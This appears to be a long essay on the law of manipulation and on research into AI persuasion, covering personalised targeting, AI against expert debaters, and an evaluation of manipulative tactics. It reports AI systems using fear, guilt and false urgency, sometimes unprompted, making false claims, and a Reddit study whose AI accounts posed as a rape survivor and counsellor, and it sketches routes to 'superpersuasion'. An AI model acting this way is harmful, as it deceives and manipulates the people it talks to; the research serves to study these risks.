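Sunstein would go further than the FTC. In his 2025 book he defends a right not to be manipulated, and defines manipulation as a form of trickery that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. He thinks people with very different moral views can accept this right. Those who care most about dignity can object that a manipulator treats someone as a tool, while those who care most about welfare can object that he replaces the person's choice with his own, although the person usually knows more about what would make their life go well.

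The obvious objection is that this describes much ordinary advertising. Neither a perfume commercial with a beautiful couple on a beach nor a puppy on a packet of toilet paper gives people anything to deliberate about. If a statute simply banned manipulation, advertisers could not tell in advance what was legal, and officials could use it against speakers they disliked. In the United States, the statute would also run into the constitutional protection of speech, which extends to truthful advertising.

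Like manipulation, lying isn't illegal in general. The law punishes only certain lies, such as fraud and perjury. Sunstein would therefore begin with particular practices that take people's money or time without their real agreement, such as hidden fees and subscriptions that are very hard to cancel. He compares the worst of these to theft. An approximate definition of manipulation explains why such practices are wrong, and more precise rules determine which of them are illegal.

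European lawmakers have answered the same objection in different ways. The AI Act's test is significant harm, and the consumer directive's is a distorted decision about a product. The annex to the proposed Digital Fairness Act comes closest to Sunstein's approach because it lists banned designs, such as false claims of scarcity and pre-ticked boxes.

A list like this works well for tricks that look the same to everyone. Personal pressure is harder to list, because the free bet that Anna gets at one in the morning is identical to one that someone else gets at noon. Lawmakers could instead ban timing or wording a message according to a customer's inferred distress. This would still allow perfume commercials and the discount on the winter coat. It would also stop the bank from timing a warning about Anna's losses to follow a quarrel, unless the rule covered only attempts to sell her something.

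Such a rule would still have to deal with the program that learns when Anna says yes without inferring that she is upset. The proposed Act might help here because, according to William Fry, it would let courts and authorities order traders to disclose how they designed their interfaces and what effect those interfaces have. If the casino's own figures showed that its offers worked mainly on people who had earlier tried to close their accounts, the casino would find it hard to claim that it was only advertising.

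## How online data are used to tailor persuasion, and how much this adds

The casino can time a free bet for the hour after one of Anna's quarrels only if it knows about the quarrel, or about something that usually goes with it. Researchers have tested how much personal data adds to persuasion, both with advertisements that reached millions of people and in tens of thousands of conversations. In most of their experiments it added little, whereas most arguments about manipulation and the law assume that this sort of knowledge makes a message much more persuasive. However, hardly any of the experiments tested data about the kind of weakness the casino is using.

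### From a trace to a message

The first step is to collect records of what people do online. David Stillwell, a psychologist at Cambridge, lists the websites they visit, the things they buy, the songs they play, the messages they post and the pages they follow on Facebook. An online casino would also have the time of every login and the size of every bet.

The next step is to infer a lasting trait or a passing state from the data. *Toward Psychoinformatics* describes a study of more than 58,000 Facebook users in which their "Likes" predicted sexuality, ethnicity or political attitudes correctly in over 80 per cent of cases. Personality was harder to predict. Predictions of the Big Five, the five broad traits that psychologists most often use to describe personality, correlated with test scores at between .29 and .43. At a correlation of .40, Likes account for only 16 per cent of the variation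 in people's scores. *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* cites a finding that an algorithm with 300 Likes judges someone's personality more accurately than their spouse does. This is compatible with the modest correlations if spouses' judgements are also not very accurate.

Even a perfect personality score wouldn't reveal that Anna gambles after quarrels. A system would need her messages or the pattern of her bets to learn that.

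Then the system picks a message from a few that a copywriter has prepared, or has a language model write a new one for each person at almost no cost. After sending it, the system measures the response, which could be a click, a deposit or a changed answer in a survey. If it counts only deposits, it will treat a night Anna regrets as a success.

Finally, the system updates its choice, though this is slow. If one wording gets 4 per cent of people to deposit money and another gets 6 per cent, the casino would have to send each to nearly 2,000 people to tell reliably which works better. Anna will never receive that many messages, so unless her own reactions are very strong, the system has to rely on what worked on similar customers.

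### What matching can add

A company with no personal data can still test its messages and send the most successful one to everybody. The gain from personalisation is therefore the average effect when each person gets the message that works best on them, minus the average effect of the best single message:

$$\text{gain} = E\left[\max_m u(m,x)\right] - \max_m E\left[u(m,x)\right]$$

Here u(m,x) is how far message m moves person x, and E is the average over everyone. Suppose there are two groups of equal size and two messages:

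| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets message A | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Everyone gets message B | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Each group gets its better message | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Each group gets its worse message | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

Perfect matching gains 1.5 points over either message alone. If the system matches people correctly only 75 per cent of the time, the average is 0.75 × 5.5 + 0.25 × 2.5 = 4.75, which halves the gain. At 50 per cent there is no gain, and below that the company would do better to send everyone the same message.

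The gain is also zero if one message is best for everyone, even if some people respond to it much more than others. If message B moved the groups by 5 points and 1 point, group 1 would still be much easier to persuade, but both groups should get message A. The data would also add nothing if a copywriter wrote a third message that moved both groups by 6 points.

A campaign can still use differences between groups to decide whom to leave alone. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* notes that average effects can hide differences between targeted groups, and cites a field experiment in which a social media campaign had no average effect on turnout but did affect it in particular groups. The formula covers this if sending nothing counts as one of the messages. A message that moves one group by 4 points and the other by minus 4 has no average effect if everyone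 gets it, but an average effect of 2 points across both groups if the campaign skips the second.

Many experiments compare people who got a matching message with people who got a mismatched one. This overstates the gain from having data, because a persuader without data would not choose to send each group its worse message. In the table, the difference between matched and mismatched messages is 3 points, twice the real gain.

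### Matching messages to personality and politics

The best-known evidence that psychological targeting works is in *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017). The researchers ran three advertising experiments on Facebook that reached more than 3.5 million people. Facebook didn't let them target personality directly, so they chose users by Likes that tend to go with a trait. Stillwell, one of the researchers, says a single Like is enough. Advertisements that matched people's extraversion or openness to experience got up to 40 per cent more clicks and up to 50 per cent more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones. These are relative increases, and very few people who see an advertisement buy anything, so 50 per cent more purchases can still mean few extra sales.

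Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that Facebook hadn't assigned the advertisements at random. Its delivery system looks for the users most likely to respond to each advertisement, so the advertisements for extraverts and introverts could have reached different kinds of people within the same target group. Those differences, rather than the match between advertisement and personality, might have produced the extra clicks. Matz and colleagues replied that this was very unlikely to explain their results, but their experiment couldn't rule it out.

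Later studies of political advertisements avoided this problem by controlling which advertisements people saw. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports that matching advertisements to personality has small effects, though in a simulation it persuaded 2,490 more people for every 100,000. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* compared advertisements that matched people's openness to experience with ones that didn't, and found that the matched advertisements were still more persuasive when people saw a pop-up warning. This suggests that disclosure may not protect people. But a comparison with mismatched advertisements probably exaggerates what a campaign would gain from the data.

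In a 2023 study, Ben Tappin and four colleagues tested a set of messages about American policy issues, then used machine learning to predict which message would work best on whom. They compared this targeting with simpler strategies, such as sending everyone the best single message. When all the messages were about the same policy, targeting did better than the alternatives by 70 per cent or more on average. But the advantage appeared mainly on one of the two issues they studied, and using more than one fact about each person added nothing. A campaign may therefore need less personal data than people fear, at least for this kind of targeting.

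Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 write messages using political and demographic facts about readers. Some readers got a message tailored to accurate facts about them, some got one tailored to the wrong facts, and others got the best untargeted message. All three kinds persuaded people more than no message did, but accurate targeting showed no advantage over the best untargeted message.

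The results may differ because Tappin and his colleagues had measured which messages worked on which people, whereas GPT-4 had to guess from someone's age or party what would persuade them. A plausible guess about what would persuade a 60-year-old conservative may be right only slightly more often than it is wrong.

### Personal data in conversation

A conversation seems to offer more chances to use personal data than a single message. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each participant argued for a randomly assigned side against either GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents, both human and GPT-4, saw the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with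 the proposition on a five-point scale before and after the debate.

The odds that people would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2 per cent higher when they debated GPT-4 with personal data than when they debated a human without it. The researchers also express this as GPT-4 being more persuasive 64.4 per cent of the time (1.812 / 2.812 = 0.644). This means that if people who debated the personalised GPT-4 were paired with people who debated a human, GPT-4 would be the more persuasive opponent in 64.4 per cent of the pairs where one opponent was more persuasive than the other. It is not the share of debates GPT-4 won, and it doesn't measure how far anyone moved. A simpler analysis puts the difference at 0.36 points on the five-point scale.

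Isolating the effect of the data requires comparing GPT-4 with the six facts to GPT-4 without them, because the comparison above changes both the opponent and what the opponent knows. The original article reported that this difference was statistically significant, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew the claim in September 2026 because of a calculation error. Personal data raised the odds by an estimated 48.7 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval −2.9 to +127.6), so the experiment is compatible with either no gain from personalisation or a large one.

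Human debaters who saw the six facts did no better than those who didn't, perhaps because they had only three or four minutes for each stage. The researchers found no real difference in style between GPT-4's arguments with and without the data. They suspect any advantage came from which issues GPT-4 raised. If so, a profile might help someone choose which issues to raise without helping them phrase the arguments.

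*Tailored Truths* (2025) tested several kinds of AI debater against static arguments. A debater that used personal information did worse than both the static arguments and a debater with simple instructions. A system that combined personalisation with statistics, which the model could make up, did better than all of them. Personal data may therefore be more useful for choosing which claim to make than for persuading people without one.

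The most precise estimate comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

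The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. In the first experiment, they gave the model the person's initial attitude and written reasons for it. In the second, they also trained models on conversations that included nine further facts about the person, such as age, ideology, party and how important they thought the issue was. In the second and third, they used the same information to help select the model's replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points (interval 0.22 to 0.64), about a twentieth of the average persuasive effect of 9.4 points in the experiments. No method added more than 1 point.

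The figure of 0.43 is a difference in average agreement, not the percentage of people who changed their minds. The experiment measures how much it helps to know a person's opinions and reasons beforehand, which is only part of what tailoring can do. A model that starts with no data still reads what the person writes, and someone arguing about immigration will usually reveal her opinion and her reasons in her first reply.

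### What moved people more than a profile

Hackenburg and colleagues also changed the models and their instructions, and most of these changes had larger effects:

| Change | Added persuasive effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal data | 0.43 |
| Selecting replies for persuasiveness, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Training a model with ten times as much computation | 1.59 |
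| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Selecting replies for persuasiveness, open models | 2.32 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing one message | 2.94 to 3.60 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o | 3.50 |

The effect of computation is an average over all the models. It was clear when the researchers gave every model the same later training, but not among commercial models, whose developers train them in different ways. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people's opinions by 11.76 points, more than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are probably much larger. The August 2024 version, thought to be the same size as the March one, moved them by only 8.62 points.

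The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift someone's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to 9, about the same as the August version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate successful conversations did not reliably make them more persuasive.

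The reward model took account of the conversation so far when choosing each reply, so some of its gain may come from personalisation that needs no profile. It also chose replies only for their predicted effect, whether or not they gave the person a good reason to change her mind. Under Klenk's definition, this would be manipulation even if every reply were true.

The researchers tried eight strategies in their instructions to the models, and the most effective was to provide many facts and pieces of evidence. It moved people by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Two strategies that pay particular attention to the listener did worse than this basic instruction. These were moral reframing, which fits an argument to the person's own values, and deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the person's views.

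Each additional checkable claim was associated with an increase of 0.30 points. If a long list of relevant facts works on most people, the best single message for everyone is close to the best message for each person, and the formula predicts a small gain from matching. This would explain why personalisation added so little here, but it wouldn't tell us much about situations where people aren't weighing evidence, such as when Anna looks at a free bet.

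Models also made more errors when they gave more facts. When the researchers told the March version of GPT-4o to use information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, because telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive. It seems more likely that the errors arose because a model that has to produce 25 facts in nine minutes runs out of true ones.

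The most persuasive combinations of model, training, instructions and personal data moved people by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among those who disagreed at the start. Nearly 30 per cent of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate. Among people who had talked to GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the original effect remained after a month.

These participants had agreed to take part in a paid study, and the researchers doubt whether people outside one would sit through long, fact-filled political conversations. Someone who leaves after one sentence won't see the other 24 facts. A profile might matter more outside a study, where a system could use it to choose a first sentence that keeps the person reading, but the experiment didn't test this.

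### Donations and Reddit

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested whether personal data can help persuade people to give money, and not only to change their rating on a scale, which costs them nothing. Participants saw six short social media posts appealing for cancer charities and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half the posts and humans wrote the other half. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a very different person.

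In the first experiment, with 658 people, the personalised posts did no better than the generic ones. In the second, with 642, each personalised post received an average of 13.7 per cent of the ten-cent bonus and each generic post 11.1 per cent, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. The posts were also competing for the same bonus, so a better post may have taken money from another charity without making anyone more generous.

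GPT-4.5's posts were the same in both experiments, but the human writers changed. In the first, graduates trained in behavioural science wrote for all kinds of people. In the second, ordinary Americans wrote for people like themselves and competed for a prize. This change might explain why personalisation helped only in the second experiment, although the results don't show that personalisation helped human posts more than GPT-4.5's. Readers in the second experiment rated GPT-4.5's generic and personalised posts about equally persuasive, at 4.94 and 4.93 out of 7, but rated its posts for the wrong audience lower, at 4.55.

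Researchers at the University of Zurich tested personalised persuasion on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. Between November 2024 and March 2025, their AI accounts posted more than 1,700 comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. In one condition, a language model first guessed the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history. This is much closer to what the 2014 commenter imagined, because the data came from posts people had written for other reasons.

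According to a draft of the results, personalised comments earned a delta about 18 per cent of the time and generic AI comments about 17 per cent, so the guesses about each person again seem to have added almost nothing. The researchers never published the study, so nobody has properly reviewed these numbers, and some of the accounts awarding deltas may have been bots.

The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and complained to the university. Their rules required people to disclose AI-generated comments, and nobody had asked the users for consent. Some of the AI accounts had also used invented identities, including those of a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. The researchers replied that they had checked each comment for harm, that the experiment would have been impossible if users had known about it, and that people needed to learn how persuasive such systems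 could be before someone malicious used them. The university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, and Reddit threatened legal action.

The argument from public benefit has some merit, since experiments with paid volunteers can't show how people respond when they aren't wary. But the forum's users had come to have other people challenge their views, and a user who confided in someone who seemed to be a fellow survivor would have been talking to a program. The invented identities also made it harder to tell how much the personal data added, since a reader might have changed her mind because the argument suited her or because she believed the writer had been through something terrible.

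### Reading a person's state from the body

All of these studies used fairly stable facts about people. Anna's politics stay the same through the week, but her mood may change, and knowing her state at a given moment could be much more useful to someone who wants to pressure her. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tried to use such momentary states directly in *Sensed but Not Told*. They had 24 people wear virtual reality headsets that could measure heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion the person held.

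In two of the conversations, the chatbot received the measurements, along with instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and not mention the measurements. In the other two it received neither. Before participants learned about the sensing, halfway through, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the measurements. Over all four conversations, their opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position with sensing than without. They moved at least one point towards it in 53 per cent of the conversations with sensing and 26 per cent of those without.

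This effect is large compared with that of giving a model someone's age and party, but the sample is very small, and the interval for the change in opinion runs from 0.06 to 1.07. It also isn't clear that the signals caused the effect, because the chatbot with sensing also had extra instructions, asked fewer questions and made more plain statements. People may have found it more persuasive because it sounded more confident. In a preliminary test, judges could see that the chatbot was adapting to emotion almost every time it had both the signals and the instruction to use them, but only 15 per cent of the time when it had the instruction alone. This shows that the signals changed its replies, but not that it read anyone's emotions correctly. A future study could settle whether a person's own signals matter by giving the chatbot the same instructions with somebody else's heartbeat.

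Participants rated the chatbot as less persuasive after the researchers told them about the sensing, but there was no clear sign that it changed their opinions any less. Everyone was told at the same point, so the lower ratings may also have come from tiredness or the order of the conversations. One participant said afterwards that she knew the chatbot was using her signals but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it". Susser and colleagues define manipulation partly by whether a person could easily become aware of the influence, so under their definition, telling her about the sensor might not have been enough to rule out manipulation.

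### The missing experiments on weak points

Public concern about targeting has mostly been about fear and distress. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* quotes a British parliamentary committee that warned, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, about relentless targeting that plays "to the fears and the prejudices of people". Matz and colleagues also warned that psychological targeting could covertly exploit weaknesses in people's character, but their own advertisements appealed to openness and to extraversion, which isn't a weakness.

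The experiments with language models have mostly used demographics or opinions that people stated themselves, and even these experiments are fairly rare. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) collected studies that compared AI with human persuaders. Only one of its 12 comparisons involved personalisation, and it came from the debates with GPT-4.

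Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, came somewhat closer to testing pressure on a weak point by writing advertisements for people high in neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel distressed. They tested whether AI could write such advertisements as well as human experts, and people chose the AI's versions 51.1 per cent of the time, which is no real difference. The comparison doesn't show whether people high in neuroticism respond more to an advertisement designed for them than to a good general one. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), some participants discuss a real decision of their own, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one. This makes the conversation matter more to them, but a personal topic is not in itself pressure on a weak point.

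The companion chatbot experiments by De Freitas and colleagues tested emotional pressure without personal data, giving everyone in a group the same reply. Studies that used personal data applied little emotional pressure. We can't simply add the two effects together, because a plea that annoys most people may be very hard for a lonely person to ignore, and an average over everyone would hide this.

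Timing could matter even more. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a free bet makes Anna 2 percentage points more likely to gamble on an ordinary night and 40 points more likely after a quarrel, and that she quarrels on two nights in a 30-night month. A bet sent on a random night would raise her chance of gambling that night by about 4.5 points on average. The effect could therefore be small on average but large at the moment a casino would choose. An ordinary survey experiment would probably miss the larger effect, because it would most likely reach her on one of the 28 nights without a quarrel.

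Direct evidence is lacking because it would be unethical to collect. To measure how well a casino can exploit distressed gamblers, researchers would have to get distressed gamblers to lose money. Wei and colleagues deliberately kept to everyday opinions and avoided personal questions about health, money or safety. Companies don't need an ethics committee's approval to vary the timing of their offers, so some may already know how well they can exploit vulnerable customers. A system that learns from responses could also find its most susceptible users without anyone planning a study.

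A bank could study part of the question without the same risk of harm. It could offer customers a free block on gambling payments, sending the offer to some at a random time and to others just after a late-night loss. It could then compare how many in each group accept and how many are still glad of it a month later. This would show whether good timing makes people much easier to persuade, but not whether fear or loneliness would make them easier still.

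## What superhuman persuasion means and whether it has been reached

A system could persuade people better than any human without knowing anything about them in advance. In the largest of the experiments using personal data, language models changed people's opinions almost as much without the data as with it. Whether this level of persuasion is superhuman depends on which humans we compare the models with.

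### Three thresholds

The lowest threshold is to beat average people. An energy company's chatbot would pass it by getting more customers to change tariff than randomly chosen people could, if those people had the same customers, the same time and a reason to try. A higher threshold is to beat the best human experts at the same task, here the company's best salespeople. The highest is to achieve effects that no human could. A chatbot might pass this one if it could persuade most homeowners to sell for half of what their homes are worth, even when they love their homes and don't need the money.

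To pass the highest threshold, a system must be able to get almost anybody to do something disastrous, which no human can do. Getting one person to do so isn't enough, because fraudsters and cult leaders have already talked people into giving up their savings, their families and sometimes their lives. OpenAI set a similar threshold in 2023. It defined the most serious level of persuasion risk as a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*.

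A system could also have a greater total effect than any human by talking to more people, even if each conversation were only as persuasive as one with a charity canvasser. An experienced canvasser may have had 10,000 conversations in a career, and a company could run that many chatbot conversations at once.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 prediction by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, and thought this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". He didn't say which humans it would out-persuade. Experiments so far mostly support the prediction if he meant ordinary people or experts, but nobody has demonstrated persuasive effects beyond those of any human. The prediction also doesn't require a narrow system,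 since an AI with ordinary human intelligence in every other respect would fit it too.

People on AI safety forums have since argued about "superpersuasion", disagreeing mostly about the highest threshold. Sceptics point out that much human persuasion is exchange. An employer can offer money and status, but a program confined to a chat window has little to give. Famous persuaders also owed a lot to their circumstances. Rasputin, for example, influenced the last tsar and his wife largely because they believed he could heal their son. Some sceptics add that people have been evolving to persuade one another for a very long time, so there may be less room for improvement than in mathematics.

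Others reply that a system able to simulate a person accurately could try thousands of arguments on the simulation and send only the best. It could also look for people who are unusually easy to influence, or attach itself to an ambitious politician. These last two approaches could be very dangerous, but they are easier than persuading almost anybody. Bostrom's AI, for example, needs to find only one gullible person to mix the vials.

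### Comparisons with ordinary people

Studies of older language models found them about as persuasive as people. Hölbling and colleagues combined the results of seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that the models were more persuasive by an average of 0.02 standard deviations (95 per cent interval −0.05 to 0.09). If people's answers on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25 points, the difference would be half a point. The results varied between studies much more than chance would explain, so the models may be more persuasive than people in some settings and less persuasive in others.

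We can also learn little from it about newer systems. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025, and the models they covered ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In seven of the twelve comparisons, people read a single message instead of having a conversation. The models did better in conversation after the researchers adjusted for differences in model and topic, but twelve results are too few to be confident about this.

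Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) ran one of the seven studies, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human online workers tried to influence how people answered a quiz. The model was more persuasive, even though the workers could earn a bonus. This passes the lowest threshold, at least for quizzes, but online workers aren't experts.

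### The contest with experts

Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues, mainly at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, ran four experiments that set AI against much stronger opponents. The experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100. A program then matched them at random with an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. Participants exchanged text messages with the persuader for a median of 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. The researchers used six models as persuaders, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and told them to argue with facts and evidence.

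The effects below are in percentage points, compared with the control group.

| Human persuaders | Number | Background | Persuasive effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | Online workers, representative of the UK | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | Top tenth of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
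| Elite debaters | 56 | Semi-finalists or better in major international competitions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | Some of the same debaters, after eight hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the proposals they expected to argue best, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation. They also earned a bonus for each conversation based on how well they did compared with AI, and the best of them won £1,000. AI still beat them by 4.6 points (interval 3.1 to 6.1). The most persuasive individual in the first two experiments, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4 points below AI's average. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of humans.

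The coaching tool let the debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. It also showed them how much each of their conversations had persuaded the other person, and what AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19 per cent more words per message and made 54 per cent more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by about a point, which could be chance. The 4.6 in the table comes from averaging AI's results over all three experiments. Compared with AI in the same experiment, the debaters trailed by 6.0 points before the coaching and 4.1 after it.

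### An advantage in speed and length

The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The researchers therefore tested an AI limited to roughly the debaters' speed and length. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6).

So at the same length and speed, AI seems to be about as persuasive as a very good debater who has had weeks to prepare. It beats experts because it can say much more in the same conversation. That advantage still matters in practice, since an election campaign has no reason to slow its chatbot down, but it differs from what people usually imagine, which is a machine that understands us better than we understand ourselves.

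The rules of the experiment may also have slowed the human persuaders, who couldn't paste in text or start typing while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers could send much longer messages, and a team of five debaters sharing such a file might have come close to AI.

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI gained its advantage by giving people more information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed one made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. People also rated the slowed AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learnt less from it. Their ratings of how well it understood them fell only about half as much.

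The evidence that the claims themselves made the difference is weaker than it appears from these numbers, because slowing the AI also changed the length of its messages and the number of claims. A fast, long reply may also leave people less time to think of objections. Liu and colleagues had linked their model's advantage partly to emphatic wording, but in the contest with experts AI used fewer emphatic words than the humans.

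If the number of claims does matter, it may be because each claim persuades people a little more, or because people take a long list as a sign of a strong case. A longer list might also be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. In that case, a long list would partly replace a profile, because a system that can give a parent 37 reasons doesn't need to know beforehand that she has children.

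### Donations and lasting effects

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from Appco UK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told Claude to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

Compared with an unrelated conversation, Claude increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence. Claude's effect was more than three times as large, though this ratio is rough because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Claude persuaded more people to give, and those who gave donated more. The canvassers were presumably more used to talking than typing, and giving away part of an unexpected pound is much easier than signing up to give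 £10 a month.

In September 2026 the researchers followed up with the participants. In the policy experiments, 2,782 people rated their proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. AI was still 1.5 points ahead. In the donation experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. Nobody knows yet whether repeated conversations would make the effects last or add up.

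The participants were paid volunteers who talked to strangers by text. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people who wouldn't join such a study may respond differently, and that AI may not beat a friend or doctor whom someone already trusts. Salespeople, negotiators and politicians might also do better than debaters. Humans might be more persuasive in speech, since they talk much faster than they type, though the researchers cite studies in which video added little to political messages.

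Within those limits, AI has passed the threshold of beating experts, but the experiments don't show anything close to the highest threshold. The debaters had picked proposals they thought they could argue for successfully, and participants could agree with a policy in a survey without giving up anything they badly wanted to keep.

### How often AI uses manipulative tactics and how well they work

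A change of 12.9 points doesn't show whether AI manipulated anyone. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, March 2026) studied manipulation more directly. It defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. The researchers measured how often a model used manipulative tactics separately from how much it changed people's beliefs and behaviour.

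Researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two food supplements. Some read cards that favoured one side. Others discussed the choice with Gemini, which the researchers had given a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. In some of these conversations, the researchers told Gemini to use particular manipulative tactics. In the rest, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive people or invent facts.

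Participants could then act on their choice. They could sign a petition or ask for professional advice, and could give up part of their bonus for a donation, an investment or a trial of a supplement. The funds, supplements and charities were fictitious, as the researchers explained afterwards.

Another language model checked Gemini's replies about public policy for eight tactics:

- appeals to guilt
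- appeals to fear
- turning people against others
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making them doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

It found at least one of these tactics in 30.3 per cent of replies when Gemini had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8 per cent when Gemini had only the goal. Gemini therefore used some of them without being asked, but the instructions made them more than three times as common.

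The effects were less consistent:

| Topic | Gemini compared with the cards | Effect of telling Gemini to manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | More people strengthened or reversed their view, and more agreed to sign a petition | No clear difference |
| Finance | More people strengthened or reversed their view, and more invested their bonus | More people strengthened their view; no other clear difference |
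| Health | More people reversed their view when Gemini had instructions to manipulate; fewer strengthened it when it had only the goal | More people reversed their view |

A safety test that only counts manipulative replies could therefore miss a model that changes people's minds without them. It could also flag a model whose clumsy threats persuade nobody. Akbulut and colleagues found that people were less likely to move towards Gemini's goal in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it turned them against others or made them doubt their surroundings. Gemini may have appealed to guilt mainly when people were already resisting, so this doesn't show that guilt backfires. The researchers also examined many such correlations without correcting for how many they examined, so a few may be due to chance.

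Results also varied by country, with participants in India differing from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. On health and public policy, for instance, participants in India were more willing to commit to an action, even though fewer of them had strengthened their beliefs. A company that tests a model only on Americans may therefore learn little about its effects elsewhere.

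The comparison with cards can't separate manipulation from ordinary persuasion. Someone who spends ten minutes asking questions about two funds may understand them better than someone who reads six cards, and may change her mind because of that. Akbulut and colleagues accept this and call their measure "persuasive efficacy". They also left personalised attacks on vulnerable people and conversations about companionship or mental health to future research.

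### Flooding someone with claims

Making a great many claims worked best for AI in the contest with experts, but none of the eight tactics covers this. Suppose a woman talks to a chatbot for 15 minutes about a plan to charge drivers for entering her city. It makes 37 factual claims in favour of the charge, nine of them wrong, and she ends up supporting it.

She probably won't notice the errors. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that it had made things up. People's feeling of having learnt a lot was also linked as strongly to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

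On the trickery accounts, the nine errors are manipulation only if somebody is trying to give her false beliefs, and the model's errors may be unintentional. On Klenk's account, even the true claims could be manipulative if the chatbot's makers, like the researchers, told it to give facts because facts persuade people best.

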